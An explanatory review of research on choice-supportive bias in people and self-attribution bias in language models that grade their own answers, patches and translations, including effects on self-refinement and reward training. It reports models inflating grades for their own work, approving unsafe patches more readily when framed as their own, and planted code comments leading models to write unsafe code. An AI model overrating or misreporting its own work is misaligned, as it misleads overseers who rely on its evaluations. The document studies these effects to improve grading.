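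Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading must occur under three general assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. Their correction does not resolve the problem with the older experiments, because the students who chose last still showed spreading, and that result does not depend on the proof.

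### Choosing blind

The objection applies only if choices reflect preferences. If the 100 people in the poster example chose at random, 50 would pick the poster they liked at 7 and 50 the one they liked at 5, so the chosen and rejected posters would each average 6 again.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tested whether people come to prefer an option they believe they chose blindly. Twenty-one participants rated how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told them that two place names would flash up too briefly to read, and asked them to choose the left or the right one, but only nonsense symbols appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two places and marked one as the participant's pick. Participants later rated these "chosen" places higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" places did not change.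 In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer made the choice and neither rating changed significantly.

This experiment is not strong evidence, because the samples were small and the rise for chosen places was not clearly larger than the change for rejected ones. However, Johansson and colleagues (2013) found similar evidence with a different method. They misled people about which option they had chosen, and found that the supposed choice affected their later preferences.

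Pooled results suggest that the effect is real but smaller than psychologists once thought. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four results that avoided the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an effect of 0.40 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias had inflated it.

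Not every test finds the effect. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) used lotteries with real payouts, such as a 40% chance of £4.20 and otherwise £1.40. Some participants first compared this lottery with a clearly worse one, and others with a clearly better one, so the first group chose it and the second rejected it, whatever they thought of it. Everyone then chose between the same lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such pairs, people picked the original lottery 6.05 times on average if they had chosen it before and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. The analysis covered 586 people, so it would very likely have detected an effect of 0.40.

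Choosing may change preferences only when there is room for reinterpretation. People can think of beaches or traffic when they consider Thailand, but a 40% chance of £4.20 means the same thing before and after the choice. That would fit the hypothesis that graders favour their own answers more when the criteria are vague. But the lottery study also differed from the holiday experiment in using real money and in measuring later choices instead of ratings. Choosing a lottery over a clearly worse version of it may also involve too little commitment to change anyone's opinion of it.

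### Vague traits and flattering definitions

The human research closest to the question about AI graders is on how people rate themselves. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, asked students to compare themselves with their peers on various traits. The students' ratings were more self-serving for vague traits, such as sensitive or idealistic, than for well-defined ones, such as thrifty or well-read.

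Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg proposed that when a trait is vague enough to describe many kinds of behaviour, people define it by whatever they do well. In another of their experiments, participants rated themselves lower when they had to use someone else's list of criteria. Writing out their own criteria first made no difference to their ratings.

Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy "Better-than-Average" Effects* gives the example of a father who thinks good driving means caution and a son who thinks it means quick reactions. Each is the better driver by his own definition. This need not be bias. The father may drive cautiously because he has always believed that good drivers are cautious, rather than having come to value caution because he drives that way. Similarly, a model's training may teach it both how to write and what to reward.

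Later studies give some evidence that people do adjust their definitions. McElwee and Dunning (1995), in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, found that people who called themselves dominant tended to associate the word with desirable behaviour. This result fits either explanation. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) give better evidence: they found that people defined success in self-serving ways when their self-esteem was under pressure. A standard that someone had always held should not depend on such pressure. But if the effect comes from protecting self-esteem, it is less clear why a language model should show it.

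People also seem partly aware that their definitions are personal. In Roy and Liersch's *I am a better driver than you think*, participants expected others to rate them lower as drivers than they rated themselves. When the skill was less ambiguous, they expected others to agree with them.

There seems to be no direct replication of the 1989 experiments, and a related study complicates their explanation. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022) replicated a 1999 experiment in which people rated themselves above average at easy skills and below average at difficult ones. With 756 participants, it also tested wordings that gave each skill an easier or a harder interpretation. Participants found both wordings less ambiguous than the original, but rated themselves above average on the easier one and below average on the harder one. A clearer definition can therefore leave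 people overrating themselves if it makes the skill sound easy. Difficulty could also explain part of the 1989 result if students found it easier to be sensitive than to be well-read.

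## Models that rate a choice they have already made

Language models often judge answers they have just given. For example, a coding agent may review its own patch, or a chatbot may reconsider a reply that is still in the conversation when a user asks "are you sure?" If the model rates its answer higher than it would rate the same words from another source, its behaviour resembles choice-supportive bias in people.

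A model shows *self-attribution bias* if it rates an answer more favourably when the conversation presents the answer as the model's own. This differs from self-preference, in which a grader prefers its own answer to another model's. Those two answers may differ in quality, style and type of mistake, whereas in the experiments below the answer stays the same, and researchers change only whether the model can see it or who appears to have written it. A grader can have one bias without the other. For example, it may favour its own prose style in unsigned essays but give the same ratings when told who wrote them.

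Language models suit this kind of experiment better than people do, because people can't be made to forget a choice. With a model, a researcher can record the choice and the model's confidence in it, then delete the choice from the conversation.

### Showing and hiding an earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this method with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then saw advice presented as coming from another language model and gave a final answer. The researchers made up the adviser, which agreed, disagreed or offered no answer, and gave it a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Gemma answered each of the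 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

The researchers calculated confidence from the scores x that the model gave the two options:

confidence in option i = exp(x_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_j / τ)

Dividing by τ makes the probabilities less extreme. The value used was 3.3, which made Gemma's confidence match its accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions. With scores of 6.6 and 0, for example, this lowers the confidence from 99.9% to 88%.

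They compared Gemma's final confidence with what probability theory prescribes. If the initial confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, confidence should change to

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, the model should become 63% sure and keep its answer. In the table, the confidence error is the model's average confidence in its first answer minus the prescribed value, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The 12% is inferred from the average for hidden answers.

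| Advice | Changed answer, hidden | Changed answer, shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Average change | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21, after adjusting for the advice.

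The rise in Gemma's confidence is better evidence of bias than the fact that it changed its answer less often. Repeating a first answer is, on average, as accurate as guessing again from the same information. But the added confidence is unwarranted, because seeing the answer gives Gemma no new information about the city and does not make the answer more likely to be right. Without advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

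With its answer hidden, Gemma overreacted when the adviser disagreed, and its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have. Gemma changed most of its answers unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77, even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Seeing its answer offset this overreaction and brought its confidence closer to the prescribed value. The difference between 13.1% and 32.5% therefore reflects both an unjustified attachment to the first answer and some useful resistance to bad advice.

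Other models showed the same bias. Showing a model its earlier answer reduced how often it changed that answer by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 in GPT-4o and 24.5 in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When GPT-4o received no advice, it changed only 0.7% of its visible answers, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones, but it changed 83.8% of its visible answers when the adviser disagreed. Disagreement therefore influenced GPT-4o much more than seeing its own answer did.

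### Whose answer it was, and whether the model could check it

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether any visible answer would have this effect by telling Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Benney and Henkel found something similar in people, whose memory did not favour an option they believed they had received at random.

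The new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to discount that model's answer, but Gemma had received no such warning about its own answers. The experiment therefore shows that the effect depends on what the model is told about an answer's source, but it does not fully separate the effect of ownership from that of reliability.

Another experiment tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer. Gemma had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right by itself. The researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own visible right answer in only 8.8%, so it was checking the question again instead of repeating its earlier answer.

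This suggests that a visible answer has less influence when the model can easily check it. The latitude questions also have right answers, but Gemma could not work them out or look them up, and it showed a strong bias on them. This fits the idea that the grader's ability to check an answer matters more than whether a right answer exists.

This evidence is limited because the two experiments differ in more than how easily the answers can be checked. Gemma chose its own latitudes, but the researchers planted the wrong even-number answers, which Gemma would never have given. Gemma also kept 25.5% of these obviously wrong answers. That figure averages over trials with different advice, so it is unclear how much of it is due to Gemma seeing the answer. A fairer test would plant wrong answers to questions of graded difficulty, and attribute each one to the model in some trials and to another model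 in others.

A third experiment used fictitious cities and gave Gemma a list of 400 cities with their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma could have checked every answer against the list, but the bias was about as strong as before. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones. Its accuracy was only 76%, so it was evidently poor at finding the right entry. The list did not protect it from the bias when it could not use the list reliably.

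The researchers also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The model, which included a term for whether the earlier answer was visible, predicted Gemma's behaviour well on multiple-choice maths problems, so the bias probably extends to maths. None of these tasks was open-ended, so we cannot tell from this study whether the bias is stronger on matters of taste.

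### Grading a patch in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested longer answers by having models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems with test suites, and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

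A model rated each patch in three settings. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation, with no author named. In the "previous turn" setting, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

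Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 8 and 9, and two failing ones get 3 and 6. The passing patch has the higher rating in all four pairs, so AUROC is 1. If the grader then raises the 6 to an 8, one pair becomes a tie, which counts as half, and AUROC falls to 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. Adding one point to every rating would have left AUROC unchanged, because general generosity doesn't affect it. AUROC falls only when the grader gets worse at telling passing patches from failing ones.

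| Patches | Fresh conversation | Previous turn | Same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Another model's, presented as the grader's own | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At 0.99, the grader puts about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order, and at 0.89 it puts about eleven in the wrong order. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 happened mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

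The grader had separated the same patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, so an inability to find the mistakes cannot explain the fall. The effect therefore differs from repeated error, because the grader could evidently identify a poor patch but rated it higher after writing it.

The bottom row suggests that placing a patch in the grader's own turn raises its rating only if the grader also wrote it. GPT-5 appears to have written the patches in both rows, with GPT-5 grading one row and Claude Sonnet 4 the other, so the rows differ in grader as well as in whether the grader wrote the patch. However, Khullar and colleagues also had other models rate one another's patches, and ratings again rose mostly when a model rated its own. They suggest that models somehow recognise their own work. Another possibility is that a patch by a different model looks out of place in the grader's reply,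 so the grader does not treat it as its own.

The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is surprising, because in the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed on LiveCodeBench, even though it wasn't told who had written the programs. The baseline may be so high partly because AUROC pools patches for different issues. A grader that recognised the hard issues and gave low ratings to all patches for them would score well without finding any particular mistake. Its score could still fall in the same-turn setting, but 0.99 would overstate how well it had checked the code.

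Khullar and colleagues found a similar shift when models judged security. They planted comments in the software that led models to write unsafe code, then asked the same models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. These results are the main argument for grading in a fresh conversation.

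### Multiple-choice questions, essays and stories

The same study included simpler tasks. For multiple-choice questions, a model rated every option, picked one, and rated them all again. The questions included 1,200 from MMLU on science and maths, 600 on ethics, and 1,000 invented questions with no possible answer, so that knowledge could not influence the ratings. Models tended to raise their rating of the option they had picked, on both factual and ethical questions.

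This is the free-choice design from psychology, so Chen and Risen's objection to it also applies here. Khullar and colleagues compared the result with a baseline in which the model also picked an option and rated all the options again, but the wording didn't present the pick as its own. That comparison should remove most of the problem. The remaining effect was weaker and less consistent across models than the effect on code.

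For essays, the researchers used 1,200 ethical scenarios and dilemmas, and asked ten models how harmful the texts were. Each text appeared either without an author or as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the models' favour were more common than shifts against them, but only three of the ten models rated the essays as less harmful on average when these appeared as their own: Claude 3.5 Haiku (by 0.74 points out of 10), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.54) and GPT-oss-20B (0.10). The other seven became more critical, including GPT-5 (by 0.65 points) and Gemma 3 27B (2.42). Across all ten, the average shift was about half a point towards more harmful. These averages could be consistent with the researchers' claim if favourable shifts were frequent but small, and unfavourable ones were rarer but larger.

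The models showed bias when rating code but little when rating essays, and this difference may come entirely from authorship. They had written the patches but not the essays, and they also showed little bias on code that another model had written.

In a test that better matches the question, models wrote short stories based on dilemmas from an internet forum and then rated how harmful the stories were. The shift in the writer's favour again tended to be largest when a model rated its own story. Self-attribution bias therefore also occurs on open-ended work. However, the stories had no reference verdict, so there is no equivalent of the AUROC result for code to show whether the graders became more or less accurate.

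### Finding merit in a chosen option

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted experiments on people more directly. In a memory test based on Henkel and Mather's, 17 models chose between pairs of options with ten features each, and then said which option each feature had belonged to. The full list was still in the conversation, so the models could have answered every question correctly. Most models were more accurate about good features when they belonged to the chosen option. The GPT models also tended to assign bad features to the chosen option, which suggests that they were linking features to it whether good or bad. Smaller models generally showed more bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

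Because better recall could hide the bias, the researchers designed another test that did not depend on memory. A model chose between two candidates, each randomly assigned three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. The researchers then told an evaluating agent which candidate "was chosen" and asked it to explain what the neutral characteristics meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Across 19 models, explanations were mostly favourable or neutral for the chosen candidate, and every model's average score for the rejected one was unfavourable.

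A neutral characteristic leaves room for interpretation, so this test is close to grading on a vague criterion. But the choice may not have caused the gap. The evaluator could also see the good and bad characteristics, and if it too favoured the chosen candidate, that preference could have affected how it rated the neutral ones. Telling some evaluators that the choice had been made at random, or reversing which candidate they were told had won, would have tested this.

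The researchers did change only "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in one comparison, which is more informative because nothing else changed. The average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. However, the published tests compare the two candidates under each wording separately and do not test whether the gap grew by more than chance.

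In the same task, 284 people with university backgrounds gave the candidate they chose an average rating of 2.11 and the other −2.17, a gap of 4.3 points. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that some models are less biased evaluators than educated people. But the people explained their own choices, whereas, according to the paper's method, a separate agent explained the choice for the models. With the wording "by you", which makes the two situations more alike, the models' gap was larger than the people's.

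### When the stated author matters

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote a patch changes its rating. They put unsafe patches in a user's message and attributed them to the grader, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. They conclude that stated authorship has little effect, and that the bias comes from the patch being in the model's own turn.

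Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since changing the stated author clearly changed the marks in their story-ingredient experiment. Three other findings about stated sources are relevant to this conflict.

| Study | What the grader judged | Change in the stated source | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Unsafe patches | The grader's own, another model's or none | Usually under 0.5 points out of 10 |
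| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients | The grader's own instead of another model's | +0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Latitudes | Another model's instead of the grader's own | Removed the bias |
| Wang and Koch | Moral dilemmas | The grader's own instead of another AI's | From +5 to +74 percentage points |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers | The grader's own instead of none | +7.1 percentage points on average |

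Part of the conflict is a matter of scale. The gap of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. For full research proposals, Chae and colleagues found an effect on the overall mark of only about 2% of the range. The two groups' descriptions could fit the same effect. Chae and colleagues emphasise that it is statistically reliable, and Khullar and colleagues emphasise that it is small compared with the effect of rating a patch in one's own turn.

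Most of the 0.43-point gap also comes from lower marks for answers labelled as another model's. Averaged over the ten graders, the "own" label raised marks by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. A developer may therefore see only a slight rise in marks after telling a grader that an answer is its own, and a larger fall after saying that another model wrote it.

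The criteria may explain some of the remaining difference. An unsafe patch contains a definite fault, but no fixed procedure can establish whether twenty story ingredients would make an original story. In the story experiment, the label's effect was 0.53 points for originality and 0.57 for how deeply the ingredients depended on one another. It was 0.29 for coherence, meaning that the ingredients don't contradict one another, which is arguably the easiest of these to check. But the effect was also small, at 0.32 points, for whether the story would be worth telling, which is a matter of taste. On research proposals, the label raised marks for novelty and excitement, had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and lowered marks for feasibility. These results only weakly support the hypothesis that models favour their own choices more when the criteria are open to interpretation.

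Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also affect its choice when the question has an answer key. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. The same model had been instructed to write that argument in a separate conversation. On average, the seven models switched to a wrong answer in 48.7% of cases when the prompt gave no author, and in 55.7% when it said that the model had written the argument itself. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, but by less than a percentage point for Gemma 4 26B.

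Here the label worked against an answer the model had just given, so the effect was not a preference for its latest choice. No condition attributed the argument to another named source, so some of the increase may come from giving the argument any source at all.

Results also depend on which models are tested. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then described a position the model had not favoured as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer that position to its original one in 91% of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The difference between attributing the position to the model itself and to another AI was 27 percentage points for Qwen-3.7-Max and only 5 for GPT-5.4.

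Small differences in wording had large effects on some models. GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 80.6% of cases when the sentence contained both "Note that" and "your", but in 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough. GPT-5.4 barely responded to either. A label that has no effect in one experiment could therefore have one with another model or a slightly different sentence.

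A model may reasonably consider a supposed earlier opinion on a moral dilemma, since that opinion may reflect values it still holds. But the models kept many of the positions they had adopted even when given an argument for their original view. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of them, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Labelling the planted position as GPT-4o's own, the user's or another AI's influenced whether GPT-4o adopted it, but not whether it kept it after the argument.

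The result for latitudes is easier to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' finding. They changed the stated author of text in a user's message, where nothing else suggested that the grader had written it. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that an answer it would otherwise have treated as its own came from another model. Telling a model that it wrote an answer may not be enough to make it favour that answer much, but telling it that someone else gave the answer can remove a bias that the conversation has already created.

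### What an earlier answer changes inside a model

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) may help explain why an answer in the model's own turn has such an effect. Armstrong put "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different one, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The earlier answer changed the odds that the model would say yes to the new question. Armstrong measured this across 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

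A model's internal activity can be represented as a long list of numbers. Armstrong subtracted the list produced after an answer of "No" from the list produced after "Yes", and found a pattern shared across topics. Removing this pattern reduced the earlier answer's influence to at most 17% of its original size in every model, while removing a random pattern left most of the influence in place. A single answer therefore changes a model's internal activity in a way that affects its later judgements on other questions.

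The trace did not always push later answers in the same direction. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed its effect. This could help explain why some graders became more critical of essays presented as their own. But Armstrong did not test grading, or compare the results with the same "Yes" or "No" in a user's message. So the trace may reflect that somebody has just said yes, whether or not the model treats the answer as its own.

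## Self-grading in critique and in training

A model that overrates its own answer does limited harm if the grade is only reported as a result. It can do more harm if the grade decides which draft the model keeps, when it stops revising, or which of its answers developers train it on. Researchers have built systems that use a model's own grades in these ways since 2022, and by 2025 laboratories were using such systems to train leading open-weight models.

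### From a second draft to a training signal

The simplest design changes the answer but not the model. Madaan and colleagues popularised it in 2023 under the name Self-Refine. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, used this version:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The same model reads the answer, lists its faults and gives it a score.
3. The model writes a new version from the prompt, the old version and the feedback.
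4. It scores the new version and keeps it only if the score has gone up.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Other versions stop as soon as the model finds nothing left to correct.

In 2022, Anthropic used critique and revision to produce training data in a method called Constitutional AI. The "constitution" is a written list of principles. The model answers a prompt that invites harmful advice, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a grader picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a *reward model*, a model whose scores are used to train another model or itself. This grader can be a different model from the one being trained.

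In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta trained a model using its own grades instead of a separate grader's. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them. Training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The updated model then wrote and scored the next batch.

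With an answer key or tests, a program can assign rewards without relying on a model's opinion. It compares the final answer with the key, or runs the tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this method with bringing models close to full marks in one year on competitions with numerical answers. But they point out that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that a proof may have no final number to compare. Models trained with such rewards still often called invalid proofs valid.

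Rubric rewards extend training to answers that no program can check. A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (total weight of criteria marked as met) / (total weight of all criteria)

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets only the first, it scores 0.5. The score rises to 0.8 if the grader wrongly passes the answer on the second.

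Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a rubric reward in which the model grades its own answers. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and compares them in pairs against criteria such as clarity and objectivity. Other criteria penalise tricks that might raise a grade without helping the reader, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good. K2 also trains on tasks with verified outcomes, and Moonshot uses these outcomes to keep updating K2 as a grader, hoping this will also improve its judgement on subjective tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that the criteria may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

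A model that grades well on verifiable tasks may not do so on open-ended ones. Roytburg and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B favoured its own losing answers only on open-ended tasks.

### Scores that rise while translations do not

Xu and colleagues tested what ten rounds of revision do to a model's grades. Their six models, all from 2023 or early 2024, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The main task was to translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, with 100 sentences per language. Each model marked its own translation by listing the errors, taking off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. For comparison, the researchers used BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a human one, and converted its scores to the same range. They then calculated

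bias = average of (model's score − reference score)

A positive bias means the model overrates its translations. The researchers also measured how lopsided the errors were, using "distance skewness", which is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and 1 when the model is wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time.

For every model, the bias grew as the rounds went on. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher marks while the BLEURT scores failed to improve. A graduate student checked 50 examples of Yoruba translation by hand and found the same pattern:

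| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

One sentence shows how this happens. In the original, a scientist says that the team now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation at −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated", but still wrote that the rats had developed diabetes. The human score was again −11, while GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0. If the procedure had ended at a perfect score, the mistranslation would have been the final version.

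The revisions did make the English more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. This may be part of the reason the models' marks rose.

The bias also grew on two verifiable tasks. In one, the model had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and a program checked whether they were all there. GPT-4 managed this in about 40% of its first drafts and GPT-3.5 in about 2%. GPT-3.5 reached 20% by around the fifth round. After that, neither model improved much, though both estimated far more progress than they made. In the other task, 100 problems from the MATH benchmark, the models' confidence in their solutions grew more than the solutions' accuracy. A fixed way to check answers therefore did not prevent the bias when the model could not use it. The study can't show whether the bias was larger on translation, because translation used a scale from −25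 to 25 and the other tasks used one from −1 to 1.

### How much of the growth is self-preference?

The bias that Xu and colleagues measured includes any overrating that a model would show no matter who wrote the text. For example, a model that reads Yoruba badly will miss errors in anyone's translation, including its own.

Choosing the best-scoring draft also increases overrating, even with a fair grader. Suppose several translations are equally good, and the grader's scores are right on average but have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The translation with the highest score will usually be one the grader has overrated by chance. On average, it is overrated by 1.03 points when there are 4 translations and by 2.07 points when there are 32. Keeping a revision only when its score goes up has a similar effect.

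This matters for another of their experiments, which imitated the first step of self-rewarding training. Three models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a Yoruba sentence and scored them. As the number of samples grew, so did the bias:

| Translations per sentence | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
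| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Selection by luck could explain much of the rise from top to bottom, but not the first row, where the model had nothing to choose from. Either way, a developer who trains on the answer the model marks highest out of 32 will tend to pick answers with errors the model can't detect.

A test using another system's translations comes closer to isolating self-preference. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini score 100 translations by Madlad400-10B, paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. All three models' bias rose after paraphrasing, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as improvements. This suggests that the models prefer their own wording, although they might have rated another model's fluent paraphrases just as highly.

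The outcome changed when the researchers replaced the models' own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the human one and reports the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Over five rounds, the BLEURT scores of all three models rose steadily. GPT-4 revised its translation about rats to describe mice that were no longer diabetic, and the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. So GPT-4 could fix the sentence once InstructScore identified the errors. But InstructScore had access to the human translation, so the result shows that an accurate critic helps, not that any second model would.

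The bias also varied with model size. It levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

*Reward Engine* (2026) cites evidence that simply prompting a model again can produce gains that researchers had credited to self-critique. A fair test of self-critique therefore needs a control in which the model tries again without criticism.

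### When leniency cancels out

In training, a generous grade does no harm if every competing answer gets the same generosity. Many laboratories use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or something like it. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a grader gives each a reward r, and the algorithm standardises the rewards within the group:

signal for answer i = (r_i − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

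Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely. If the grader adds the same bonus b to every reward, the average also rises by b and the standard deviation stays the same:

((r_i + b) − (average + b)) / (standard deviation) = (r_i − average) / (standard deviation)

The bonus disappears. Since one model wrote the whole group, a fixed bonus for its own work has no effect on what it learns.

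False passes are different because only some answers receive them. In a group of eight answers, four right and four wrong, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an accurate grader produces an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the grader also passes two of the wrong answers, the average rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43.

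| Answers | Signal with accurate grades | Signal with two false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong, passed by mistake | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Two wrong, failed | −1.00 | −1.73 |

The two bad answers now get the same positive signal as the four good ones. In general, if the grader passes a share q of the group, each passing answer gets a signal of √((1 − q)/q) and each failing one gets −√(q/(1 − q)).

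The harm depends on whether the grader keeps passing the same mistakes. If the false passes are random, wrong answers still get −0.58 on average and right ones +0.58, so training continues in the right direction, but the gap between the two averages shrinks from 2 to about 1.15. If the grader overlooks one particular mistake every time, that mistake always gets a positive signal and becomes more common. One would expect this second pattern from a model that repeats its own errors when grading.

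The signal can even reverse. Suppose seven of the eight answers contain the same mistake, and the grader makes it too when it solves the problem again, so it marks the one right answer as wrong and the other seven as right. The right answer then gets −2.65 and the seven wrong ones get +0.38, so training pushes the model away from the right answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further risk in open-ended tasks. Suppose a grader scores eight equally good essays, giving 7.1 out of 10 to the four whose phrasing is slightly more familiar to it and 7.0 to the others. After standardisation, the signals are +1 and −1, as large as the difference between right and wrong answers to a maths problem. A preference far too small to matter in a ranking can therefore shape what a model learns, if it varies within the group and nothing else separates the answers. Moonshot's published objective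 for Kimi K2 subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences stay small.

Rubrics can lose information in the opposite way. If a grader marks a vague criterion as met in all eight answers, the criterion adds the same amount to each score and has no effect on training. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses this in its method for writing new criteria. It gives a model a list of the existing criteria that came up on nearly every attempt, and tells it to replace those that cover a real concern with more precise ones that are easier to check.

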